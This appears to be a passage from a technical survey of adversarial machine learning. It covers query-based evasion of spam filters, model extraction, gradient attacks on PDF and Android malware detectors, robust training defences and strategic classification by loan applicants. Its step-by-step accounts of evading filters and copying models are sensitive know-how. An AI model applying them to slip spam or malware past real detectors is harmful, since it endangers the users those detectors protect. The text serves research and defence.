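Lowd and Meek tested this second search on two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other logistic regression, which the paper calls maximum entropy. The filters used almost 290,000 yes/no features and were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. Each filter's threshold allowed it to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, although some of those apparent errors came from recipients' inconsistent labelling.

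A real sender could not guess all 290,000 features, so the simulated sender could change only words from a list. Lowd and Meek tried a dictionary of 23,000 English words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, and 1,000 random English words. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list. Each added or disguised word counted as one change.

| Filter and word list | Median cost | Highest cost | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
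|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 723 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 761 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 759 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Logistic regression, dictionary | 10 | 49 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Logistic regression, common words | 12 | 72 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Logistic regression, random words | 12 | 64 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

In every setting, the worst result required 1.5 times the minimum amount of change, below the limit of twice the minimum. The shorter word lists seem better for a sender, because replacing the dictionary with 1,000 common words saved more than 100,000 queries against logistic regression and typically added two words to the disguise.

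These figures leave out the runs in which the sender never found a starting pair, two messages that differ in one feature and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. That happened in 16.3 per cent of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent of those against logistic regression. The sender could swap only words in the body, and sometimes other features, such as those in the subject line, determined the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek thought, plausibly, that a real sender could change the subject or start from different messages.

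Evading naive Bayes took two to three times as many word changes as evading logistic regression. Logistic regression had more words with very large weights, so a sender could get a message past it by changing fewer words. Fewer changes also meant fewer combinations to test, and so fewer queries.

### Finding words that work in many messages

A sender with millions of messages would rather have one list of words that works for most of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion study from the same year, Lowd and Meek measured how many words such a list needs to get half of the blocked spam through. They used the same Hotmail data and the same two types of filter.

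When the sender chose words without querying the filter, random dictionary words made the messages look slightly more like spam. The most common words in news reports, conversation and other ordinary English helped, but the sender would have needed about 850 or more to get a message past the filter. Words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam worked better, and a sender can find them by comparing public collections of both. With the best such list, the sender needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression. However, the sender could not know in advance which collection to use, because the news articles that gave the best list for naive Bayes gave the worst for logistic regression.

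The sender can shorten the list considerably by querying the filter. The sender first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one dictionary word at a time. Any word that gets the message delivered is a good one. To find the best of these, the sender adds a word typical of spam to the same message and tests which good words can outweigh it.

| Method | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Logistic regression: words (queries) |
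|---|---|---|
| Comparing word frequencies | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Taking the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searching for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Logistic regression missed 31 per cent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, at the same rate of false alarms. But adding just its most innocent word to a typical blocked message closed 63 per cent of the gap between the message's score and the score needed to pass, against 13 per cent for naive Bayes. Training logistic regression to keep its weights smaller raised the number of added words needed to pass by 60 to 100 per cent, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

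Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how much mail the list will be used for. Lowd and Meek reckoned that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable in order to deliver 10 million, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. The list of best words had cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 87 per cent and the amount that logistic regression blocked by more than 99 per cent. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters with examples of the disguised spam, both blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But the simulated sender did not then look for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than senders can find new lists.

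### Filters with curved boundaries

The search for weights works only on filters that have weights. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the problem to classifiers in which one class forms a *convex* set, meaning that a straight line between any two inputs in the set never leaves it. Both classes are convex in a linear classifier. One class is convex in many anomaly detectors, such as those that accept everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour and flag the rest.

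If the flagged inputs form the convex set, the sender can find a low-cost evasion without mapping the boundary. Suppose that each unit of change in a feature has a fixed cost. The inputs that the sender can reach from the original at a cost of at most $C$ then form a diamond, and each corner is a change to a single feature at cost $C$. With $D$ features there are $2D$ corners, because each feature can go up or down. If the classifier flags every corner, it must also flag everything inside the diamond, by convexity, so no evasion costs less than $C$. If it passes a corner, the sender has an evasion at cost $C$. The sender raises $C$ in the first case and lowers it in the second, using a form of binary search, until the lower and upper limits on the minimum evasion cost nearly meet.

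With $L$ halving steps, this takes about $L \times D$ queries, the same number as Lowd and Meek's method for continuous linear classifiers. A refined version takes about $L + \sqrt{L} \times D$. Nelson and colleagues proved that no method can always succeed with fewer than $D$ queries.

The problem is harder when the accepted inputs form the convex set, as in the anomaly detector. The evasion that requires the smallest change may then alter several features at once and lie between the corners, so Nelson and colleagues used a method based on random walks through the accepted set. The number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$, which is polynomial but comes to about 10 billion with 100 features.

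Euclidean cost can put evasion out of reach altogether. When the flagged set is convex, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features. By their formula, guaranteeing a cost within twice the minimum takes at least 1.3 million queries with 100 features and more than 2 trillion with 200. (A linear classifier is an exception, because a sender who has measured its weights can calculate the cheapest Euclidean change directly.)

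These counts leave out obstacles that real senders face. In *Classifier Evasion* (2010), Nelson and colleagues pointed out that the sender has to submit actual emails, and that some combinations of feature values may not match any possible email. Large numbers of queries also attract suspicion, although senders can spread them over many accounts. A filter that retrains on the mail it receives may change while the sender is testing it.

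### Secrecy and random decisions

Vorobeychik and Li (2014) argued in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that keeping a filter's design secret offers little protection in the long run. The owner chose the filter from some family of classifiers, using a learning method that works efficiently for that family. An attacker can collect messages with the filter's decisions and run the same method on them. Because the filter belongs to the family and fits its own decisions perfectly, the method will find a close copy with enough examples.

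The argument assumes that the attacker has plenty of data and can learn a classifier from the same family as the filter. It also guarantees only that the copy will agree with the filter on typical mail, while the attacker needs it to be right about unusual, altered messages.

The owner could also defend against copying by training two filters and choosing between them at random for each message. If the filters disagree on a share $\Delta$ of messages and the first is used with probability $p$, even an attacker with unlimited data will have a copy that is wrong on a share $\Delta \times \min(p, 1-p)$ of messages. This error is largest when each filter is used half the time.

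Vorobeychik and Li found that such an even split is the best policy against a *targeted* attack, in which someone crafts a single input to fool one of the filters. The attacker always succeeds if the owner uses that filter and succeeds with probability $1-\Delta$ if the owner uses the other, so the overall chance of success is $1-\Delta/2$.

Accurate filters seldom disagree. Two filters that are each wrong on 5 per cent of messages can disagree on at most 10 per cent, so the attacker still succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. Less accurate filters would protect better against targeted attacks but make more mistakes on everything else. In experiments on email from the Enron corpus, randomising helped less as the owner trained on more data, because the two filters became more alike.

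The owner usually does best to use the more accurate filter every time against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs. Vorobeychik and Li placed spam closer to this kind of attack. Lowd and Meek had also doubted that inconsistent answers would stop a spam sender, who can repeat a test and average the results. If the filter answered at random only near the threshold, the sender could even tell from the inconsistency that a message was close to getting through.

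### Query limits and copied models

Researchers now use the term *model extraction* for copying a model by querying it. Someone with an accurate copy knows the weights and can work out evasions in private.

Each yes/no answer reveals very little, but many systems return more. Nelson and colleagues noted that if a linear classifier reports its score, a person can solve for the weights with one more query than there are features, which would be six queries for the five-word filter. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services returned enough information, such as confidence values, for outsiders to copy linear models and decision trees efficiently.

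Explanations can reveal even more. A lender may tell a refused applicant the smallest change that would reverse the decision, called a *counterfactual*. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved that a single counterfactual reveals the boundary of a linear classifier if "smallest" refers to Euclidean distance. This is because the smallest such change runs along the weight vector, as the first section showed.

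If the lender instead minimises the sum of the changes, the answer may mention only one feature. Otto and colleagues showed that one more counterfactual than the number of features is then normally enough to copy the model. Their proofs assume that the lender returns the exact optimum and that features can take any value, so rounding or fixed features would make copying harder.

Neural networks that return only a class are much harder to copy exactly, but it is possible. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, examined an attack by Carlini and colleagues that was supposed to need only a polynomial number of queries. The attack recovers a neuron's weights by finding inputs at which the neuron switches on or off. Ito and colleagues found that some neurons in deep networks are almost always on, and that the number of queries needed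 to find where they switch can grow exponentially with depth. They proposed inferring the missing weights from the next layer instead. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made the extraction several orders of magnitude faster by replacing one of its slowest calculations.

An approximate copy can take far fewer queries to build. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes copying an image classifier with 5,000 queries. The copy reached 81.58 per cent accuracy on a ten-class test, while an earlier method using the same number of queries reached 12.57 per cent, only slightly better than guessing.

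Owners can respond by limiting queries or making each one take more effort, for instance by requiring a small computation. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that owners must balance such controls against convenience for ordinary users. A limit on each account may also be easy to get round. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that attackers can pay for more access or divide their queries among several accounts, and finds that a larger query allowance mostly overcame the defence it tested.

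More queries do not always produce a better copy of a model. *MISLEADER* (2025) describes a defence for image classifiers that kept copies inaccurate even when attackers had many more queries. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), one method of copying language models produced markedly less capable copies with 10,000 queries than with 1,000.

Those studies measure how well someone can copy a model, but a spam sender can evade a filter without a good copy. A limit of 5,000 queries might prevent a good copy and still let a sender find the 20 words that got half of the blocked mail past logistic regression. No query limit would have stopped the sender who compared word frequencies, because that method doesn't query the filter.

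## Malware detectors and the limits on what can be changed

A spam sender can add almost any word to a message, but a malware author has to keep the program working, which limits the features that can change. Malware detectors also need not be linear, so there may be no list of weights for an attacker to recover. Research on malware detectors since 2013 suggests that nonlinearity hinders evasion less than one might expect, and that the limits on features hinder it mainly when the detector's designer takes them into account.

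### Following the slope of the score

In a linear classifier, raising a feature by one unit always changes the score by that feature's weight, but in other classifiers the effect depends on the rest of the input. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) therefore measured the slope of the score at the current input, changed the input slightly, and measured again.

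Their attacker does not look for the minimal evasion cost. Instead, the attacker accepts a fixed limit on the total change and pushes the score as low as possible within it:

$$\min_{x'}\ \text{score}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that the owner could catch an input lying just past the threshold by adjusting the threshold slightly.

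The search, known as gradient descent, goes as follows:

1. Calculate how fast the score changes with each feature at the current input.
2. Take a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. If the step exceeds the distance limit, move back to the edge of the permitted range.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

Biggio and colleagues applied this to neural networks and to *support vector machines* (SVMs), which are classifiers trained to leave a wide margin between the two classes. The simplest SVM is linear. Another version, with a *radial basis function* (RBF) kernel, scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples:

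$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, $\alpha_i$ is the influence of that example, $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and $b$ is a constant. Moving away from malicious examples or towards legitimate ones lowers the score.

Gradient descent can get stuck on such classifiers. Far from every training example, all the similarities are close to zero and the score is almost flat. Neural networks can have the same problem. The networks in this study converted their output into a value $g$ between 0 and 1, and this conversion multiplies the slope by $g(1-g)$. That factor is 0.25 when $g$ is 0.5, but about 0.001 when $g$ is 0.999. If a network classifies a file as malicious with very high confidence, a step barely changes the score and the search stops.

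Biggio and colleagues therefore gave the search a second aim, which they called *mimicry*: to move towards regions where known legitimate files are common. This makes the route less direct, so an evasion may need more changes, but it gives the search a direction to follow where the score is flat.

### The PDF test

PDF files can carry malicious code in embedded objects, and keywords in the file describe what each object is. The detectors in the test counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, split them in half at random for training and testing, and averaged the results over five such splits. They set each detector to flag 0.5 per cent of legitimate files. The simulated attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any, because removing an object is likely to corrupt the file.

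The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after only 5 to 10 additions. The attacker raised the count of the most useful keyword to the permitted maximum of 100, then moved to the next, as expected for a linear cost (see the first section).

The RBF SVM resisted evasion better than the linear one. The neural networks seemed much more robust still, largely because the search had stopped early. With mimicry, the attacker evaded the neural networks far more often and also did better against some RBF detectors. Against the linear SVM, whose slope is never zero, mimicry only slowed the attacker down.

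Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who had only 100 files, labelled by the detector, and trained a substitute detector on them. Without mimicry, evasions developed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than those developed on the real detector. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes these as the first results to show that non-linear malware detectors could be vulnerable to evasion, contrary to an earlier report.

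The test was small, and all the detectors relied on keyword counts. Many of the keywords the attacker added most often appear mainly in legitimate files but are easy to add to malicious ones. Biggio and colleagues questioned whether anyone could reliably detect malicious PDFs from such features alone.

### Many small changes

The PDF attacker makes large changes to a few features, while someone altering a photograph can make a small change to every pixel. If a linear classifier has 1,000 features with an average absolute weight of 0.1, shifting every feature by 0.05 in the direction that helps the attacker moves the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 5. Shifting only one feature by that amount would typically move it by 0.005.

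The direction of each shift matters. If all the weights are 0.1 in size and the shifts have random signs, the shifts mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.16. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against deliberate changes of the same size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. They argued that the main cause was that networks behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas earlier explanations had blamed non-linearity and overfitting. They also used this account to derive a quick attack, shifting every pixel up or down by the same small amount according to the sign of its slope.

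The linear explanation was generally accepted by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the explanation implies that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. The test found that they lay on different pieces, and that the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did.

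That result is evidence that the explanation isn't literally true of deep networks. The calculation for linear classifiers is exact and isn't affected. The quick attack can still work, since a score can fall steadily along a path that crosses many pieces.

### Matching the penalty to the attacker

The owner of a linear classifier can use the same arithmetic to defend it. If an attacker changes the features by amounts $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the score changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. How far the score can fall depends on what limits the attacker. The last column of the table applies each limit to the filter from the first section, whose weights are 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and −2.

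| Limit on the attacker | Greatest fall in score | Five-feature filter |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature changes by at most ε | ε × sum of the absolute weights | 9.5ε |
| The Euclidean distance is at most ε | ε × length of the weight vector | 4.5ε |
| The changes add up to at most ε | ε × largest absolute weight | 3ε |

Each measure of the changes is a *norm*, a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. The matching measure of the weights is its *dual norm*:

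$$\lVert w\rVert_* = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le 1}\ \sum_i w_i\delta_i.$$

A change of size at most ε can therefore lower the score by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. If the features are continuous and can move freely, the smallest change that evades the classifier has size equal to the gap divided by the dual norm of $w$. For a gap of 3.5, this gives 0.37, 0.78 and 1.17, the same values as in the first section.

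An owner can prepare for the worst change while training the classifier. Let $m$ be the distance of a training example from the threshold, positive if it is on the correct side. An SVM gives the example a loss of $\max(0,\,1-m)$ and tries to make the total loss small. An attacker who can make a change of size ε reduces $m$ by up to $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$, so the worst-case loss is

$$\max(0,\ 1-m+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*).$$

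Reducing the dual norm of the weights limits the damage an attacker can do, but scaling down every weight doesn't help if the gap between the two classes' scores shrinks in the same proportion. The classifier's owner needs weights that give a large gap relative to the dual norm.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact version of this result. Suppose an attacker has a total budget $c$ to spend on changing the training examples, and no linear rule separates the examples perfectly. Training against the worst use of that budget is then the same as minimising

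$$c\,\lVert w\rVert_* + \sum_i \max(0,\ 1-m_i).$$

Each unit of change can raise the total loss by at most $\lVert w\rVert_*$. It raises the loss by exactly that much if the attacker applies it to an example already on the wrong side, and there is always at least one. *Regularisation*, the common technique of adding a penalty on the weights, therefore amounts to training against an attacker.

The right penalty on a classifier's weights depends on how the attacker changes the features. An ordinary SVM penalises the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which suits attacks whose size is measured by Euclidean distance. If the attacker wants to change few features, a penalty on the largest weight is more suitable because it spreads influence evenly across the features. If the attacker makes small changes to every feature, the better choice is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which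 tends to set many of them to zero.

If one detector has weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and another has ten weights of 1, an attacker who wants to lower the score by 5 needs to remove two features from the first or five from the second. But lowering every feature by a small amount ε reduces both scores by 10ε, so the even weights give no extra protection against this attack. A designer who assumes the wrong kind of attacker can therefore choose the wrong defence.

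### Spreading the weight over more features

Researchers recommended even weights before this derivation existed. Globerson and Roweis (2006) warned in *Nightmare at test time* against relying too much on any single feature, since it might be missing when the classifier is in use. Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed several ways to spread the weight in spam filters in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. One was to train many linear classifiers on random subsets of the features and average their weights. A weak feature gets more weight in the subsets that leave out the strong ones. The average is still a single linear classifier, so it takes no longer to run, but it may make more mistakes on unaltered mail because it relies less on the strongest features.

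*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compared penalties using SVMs for spam and PDF malware. In both tests, the SVM that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. It also needed almost every feature, a disadvantage on phones and other small devices. Combining penalties on the largest weight and on the sum of the weights kept much of the protection with far fewer features.

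The main test on Android apps comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* They modified Drebin, a linear SVM that inspects an app's code and declared permissions without running the app, by putting an upper and a lower limit on every weight. The data contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. They kept the 10,000 features, out of more than a million yes/no features, that best distinguished the two classes. They trained each detector on 30,000 apps and measured how much malware it caught while flagging 1 per cent of harmless apps, repeating the experiment ten times.

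The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60 per cent when an attacker who knew the weights changed two features. The SVM with limited weights fell to the same rate after fifteen changes. Its largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, so no single change could lower its score by much.

Demontis and colleagues also tested a detector based on Kolcz and Teo's averaging, made from 50 SVMs that each used half of the features and 80 per cent of the training apps. Its largest weight was about 1, and it was less robust than the detector with limited weights. On unaltered apps, however, it did best of all the detectors, catching more than 96 per cent of the malware, slightly more than the detector with limited weights.

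The attacker mostly added features typical of harmless apps when facing the ordinary SVM, but mostly removed features when facing the detector with limited weights. Removing features without breaking an app is harder than adding them, so the number of changes alone may understate the protection that limiting the weights provides.

Some newer defences extend the averaging idea. They choose each classifier's features partly for how hard they are to manipulate, and a random selection of the classifiers decides each case, so an attacker cannot tell which ones to evade.

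### Which changes leave the program working

The PDF attacker could only add keywords. If the same rule applied to the five-word filter from the first section, the sender could not remove any of the four incriminating words. Adding the fifth word would lower the score from 7.5 to 5.5, still above the threshold of 4, so the sender could not evade the filter. But if the filter counted occurrences, adding the word twice would lower the score to 3.5, and the message would get through. A detector that records only whether a feature is present prevents an attacker from lowering the score further by repeating an innocent feature.

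An attacker could not evade a linear detector without negative weights by adding features to a file, because additions could never lower the file's score. But such a detector could not use any feature as evidence that a file is legitimate.

Rules like these can also make measures of robustness misleading. Demontis, Russu and colleagues measured how even each classifier's weights were, expecting classifiers with more even weights to be more secure. On the PDF data, the classifier trained with their mixed penalty had less even weights than the ordinary SVM but was more secure. The measure covered all the weights, but an attacker who can only add keywords can exploit only the negative ones.

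Changing one feature may also change others. If an attacker removes a feature of weight 2 but the replacement code introduces another of weight 1.5, the score falls by only 0.5, though a cost function that treats features separately would predict a fall of 2. Demontis, Melis and colleagues noted that hiding one suspicious function call in an Android app can add others that look suspicious.

In the worst case, no working file has the feature values that the attacker calculated. Biggio and colleagues thought keyword counts were simple enough to avoid this problem, unlike features based on short overlapping sequences of data, where changing one item alters several features at once.

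### Features that can replace one another

Feature-based costs can make evasion look too easy, because some changes are not feasible. They can also make it look too hard, because an attacker can substitute one feature for another. If a spam sender replaces "money" with "cash", Lowd and Meek's cost function counts two changes, one word removed and one added, even though the message means the same. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) groups interchangeable features and assigns a much lower cost to swaps within a group. The same problem arises with malicious scripts, because several Unix commands can do the same job.

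Leaving features out is risky when an attacker can substitute one feature for another. Designers often drop features that add little accuracy, partly to avoid overfitting. If a spam filter uses "money" but has dropped "cash" as redundant, a sender can replace "money" with "cash", which the filter ignores.

Li and Vorobeychik measured this effect on Enron emails, training naive Bayes, two types of SVM and neural networks on between 5 and 1,000 features. When they simulated evasion, the number of features that gave the fewest errors generally rose. Evasion also caused more errors when the sender had more substitutes to choose from.

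One remedy is to replace each group with a single feature that records whether any member is present. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the feature unchanged. The remedy worked well on the Enron emails but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, and it protects only against substitutes the designer has thought of.

The other remedy is to choose the weights while predicting how each attacker will respond to them. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), Li and Vorobeychik did this for linear classifiers with yes/no features. Their filter clearly outperformed an SVM that penalised its largest weight. One likely reason is that the dual-norm argument allows features to take any value and legitimate examples to change as well, whereas here only spam senders adapt. However, the method could handle only dozens of features.

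For larger problems, Li and Vorobeychik proposed repeated retraining. The owner trains a classifier, calculates how attackers would evade it, adds those evasions to the training data as malicious examples, and trains again. The process ends when the simulation produces no new evasions. This usually took 5 to 20 rounds.

When the process ends, the loss on the enlarged training set is at least as large as the loss the simulated attackers can cause on the original examples. This gives the owner an upper limit on the damage, but only if the simulated attackers find the best evasions. Li and Vorobeychik found that retraining worked with thousands of features, barely reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs, and still helped when real attackers behaved somewhat differently from the simulated ones.

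### Features an attacker must keep

A simulated attacker may also be too powerful. If it can erase any feature, a detector trained against it learns not to rely on any feature, including those that real malware needs. Tong and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that PDF detectors trained against such simulated attacks could still do poorly against attacks that produced working malicious files.

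Tong and colleagues' solution was to identify *conserved features*, which an attacker cannot change individually without disabling the malicious function. They found such features in all three of the detectors they studied that use yes/no features. Training a detector to use as few features as possible did not identify them, presumably because a feature can be essential to an attack without being the best statistical sign of one. When the simulated attacker was barred from changing conserved features, the hardened detectors became substantially more robust to real attacks.

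This finding qualifies the advice to spread weights evenly, because a large weight is dangerous on a feature that an attacker can change but useful on one that the attacker must keep. The method of Demontis, Melis and colleagues allows a different pair of limits for each weight, although their experiment used the same pair for all of them. Even a heavily weighted conserved feature gives little protection if an attacker can outweigh it by adding innocent features. The definition of a conserved feature also covers only changes to one feature at a time, so an attacker might still replace a conserved feature with something else that does the same job.

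An owner also cannot simply discard every feature that is easy to remove. Demontis, Melis and colleagues trained a detector only on features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, because they assumed an attacker could not remove those features without damaging the app. Even with no attack, this detector caught significantly less malware than the detectors that also examined the code.

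Using all the features did not solve the problem either. When an attacker changed many of them to imitate harmless apps, the malicious apps ended up with almost the same feature values as the harmless ones, and no choice of weights could have separated the two. The owner would have needed different features, such as ones recorded while the app was running.

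## Applicants who adapt to a published scoring rule

Unlike malware authors, many people who adapt to a classifier mean no harm and only want a loan or a school place. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with the finding that pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A school could use the number of books to select pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this *gaming*. It breaks no rules but changes the feature without changing what the school wants to predict. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, note that even creditworthy Americans routinely open extra credit lines to improve their credit scores.

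Lenders keep their scoring rules secret partly because they fear that applicants will game them. Hardt and colleagues thought secrecy unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Some laws also require openness. The researchers therefore asked how accurate a classifier can be if its owner publishes it. This is the problem of *strategic classification*, which means designing classifiers for people who will adapt their features to the rule to get a favourable decision.

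### A lender that moves first

The game between a lender and its applicants goes as follows:

1. The lender publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants according to their features.
2. Each applicant sees the rule and may change their features from $x$ to $x'$ at a cost of $c(x,x')$.
3. The lender applies the rule to the changed features.

The lender wants to accept the people who would repay. In the basic model, changing features has no effect on repayment, so the right decision depends on an applicant's original features.

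A game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds is a *Stackelberg game*. The lender cannot revise the rule after seeing the applications, so it has to predict the responses in advance. Brückner and Scheffer studied such a game in 2011 for linear classifiers, with squared Euclidean distance as the cost. (In the 2004 spam game, by contrast, the owner began with a filter that made no allowance for adaptation.)

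An applicant's best response is the $x'$ that maximises

$$\text{gain} \times f(x') - c(x,x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 if the rule accepts $x'$ and 0 if it rejects it. Applicants whom the rule already accepts therefore change nothing. The others make the cheapest change that gets them accepted, provided that it costs less than the loan is worth to them.

Suppose a lender accepts anyone who scores at least 600 points. (Here a high score leads to acceptance, whereas in the spam filter it led to blocking.) Applicants with a true score of at least 600 would repay, and the rest would not. Raising a score by ten points costs 1, and a loan is worth 5 to every applicant. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 50 points to get a loan, so everyone with a true score of at least 550 is accepted. This assumes that applicants who would exactly break even raise their scores. Hardt and colleagues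 assume the opposite, which matters only for applicants with a true score of exactly 550.

The lender can respond by publishing a higher cutoff. The last column of the table gives the average cost of reaching the cutoff for applicants who would repay, assuming their true scores are spread evenly from 600 to 700.

| Published cutoff | True scores that pass | Lender's mistakes | Cost of passing for someone truly at 600 | Average cost for those who would repay |
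|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 and up | accepts 550 to 599 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 575 and up | accepts 575 to 599 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| 650 | 600 and up | none | 5 | 1.25 |
| 675 | 625 and up | rejects 600 to 624 | 7.5, so not worth it | 2.81 |

A cutoff of 650 admits exactly the right people, because only applicants whose true score is at least 600 can afford the extra points needed to reach it. But everyone with a true score between 600 and 649 has to pay for points that don't reflect their creditworthiness, just to be recognised as creditworthy.

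Shrivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear rules. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the cost of raising it by one unit, the lender should add

$$\text{gain} \times \max_i \frac{w_i}{a_i}$$

to the cutoff, which is 5 × 10 = 50 points in the example. Once applicants have adapted, the new rule makes the same decisions that the old one would have made on unaltered features. A lender who knows the costs, and whose applicants all face the same ones, therefore loses no accuracy to gaming.

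### What the lender can compute

The lender in the example only had to move a cutoff. Finding the best rule of any kind can be much harder, and the difficulty depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues obtained their main positive result for *separable* costs, which have the form

$$c(x,x') = \max\{0,\ c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}.$$

In the simplest case, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same function, which assigns a price to each set of features. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs the price of the 50 extra books, and going back to 50 costs nothing.

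Under such costs, an applicant can move for free between any two sets of features with the same price. If the lender accepts one of them, everyone who can afford that price will qualify. Only the price of the cheapest accepted set matters, so the lender may as well accept everyone whose features have at least that price. A combination of features that predicts repayment well doesn't help the lender if people who would default can copy it for free.

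The lender then only has to find the right cutoff, using a sample of past applicants who had not adapted their features and whose repayment it knows:

1. For each past applicant, it finds the highest cutoff that this person would have paid to reach. In the example, that is their true score plus 50.
2. For each of these cutoffs, it counts the mistakes it would have made on the sample after everyone had adapted.
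3. It publishes the cutoff with the fewest mistakes.

With enough examples, the lender can get as close as it likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve. Hardt and colleagues' formula implies that about 400,000 examples guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate within ten percentage points of the best possible. This guarantee covers the worst case, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat an ordinary SVM even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were considerably wrong.

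Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard. This holds even if the lender knows in advance who would repay and the cost behaves like a distance. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, roughly a rule that no small change would improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same. Most theorists believe they are different.

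Separable costs make the problem tractable, but they are not very realistic. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, point out that under such costs, moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction. But a student with an average grade of 85 and a score of 1500 on the SAT, an American admissions test, would have to work to get a grade of 95 and a score of 1300, and a student who started with the second pair would have to work to get the first.

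Shrivastava and colleagues' cost function avoids this by adding a cost for every increase in a feature and subtracting nothing for decreases. The best linear rule then keeps the weights that predict repayment and changes only the cutoff.

### Who pays for the accuracy

Milli and colleagues objected that earlier work had measured only the lender's success. They defined the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it:

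$$\text{social burden} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\ \Big|\ \text{would repay}\Big].$$

This is the last column of the table. It includes people who would find the cost too high and give up.

They prove that any cutoff that is more accurate for the lender than the unadjusted cutoff also increases the social burden. The proof assumes that moving to features with a higher chance of repayment always costs something and that moving to features with a lower chance is free. The lender's most accurate cutoff, 650 in the example, therefore imposes a greater burden than any lower cutoff that improves on 600. A cutoff above 650 would leave both the lender and the applicants worse off.

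A lender could also choose a cutoff in between. If applicants' scores are evenly spread, a cutoff of 625 removes half of the mistakes while imposing a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues suggest this kind of compromise for aid organisations that use classifiers after a disaster. The people most in need may find it very hard to change what the rule measures, but accepting everyone who games it would use up scarce supplies.

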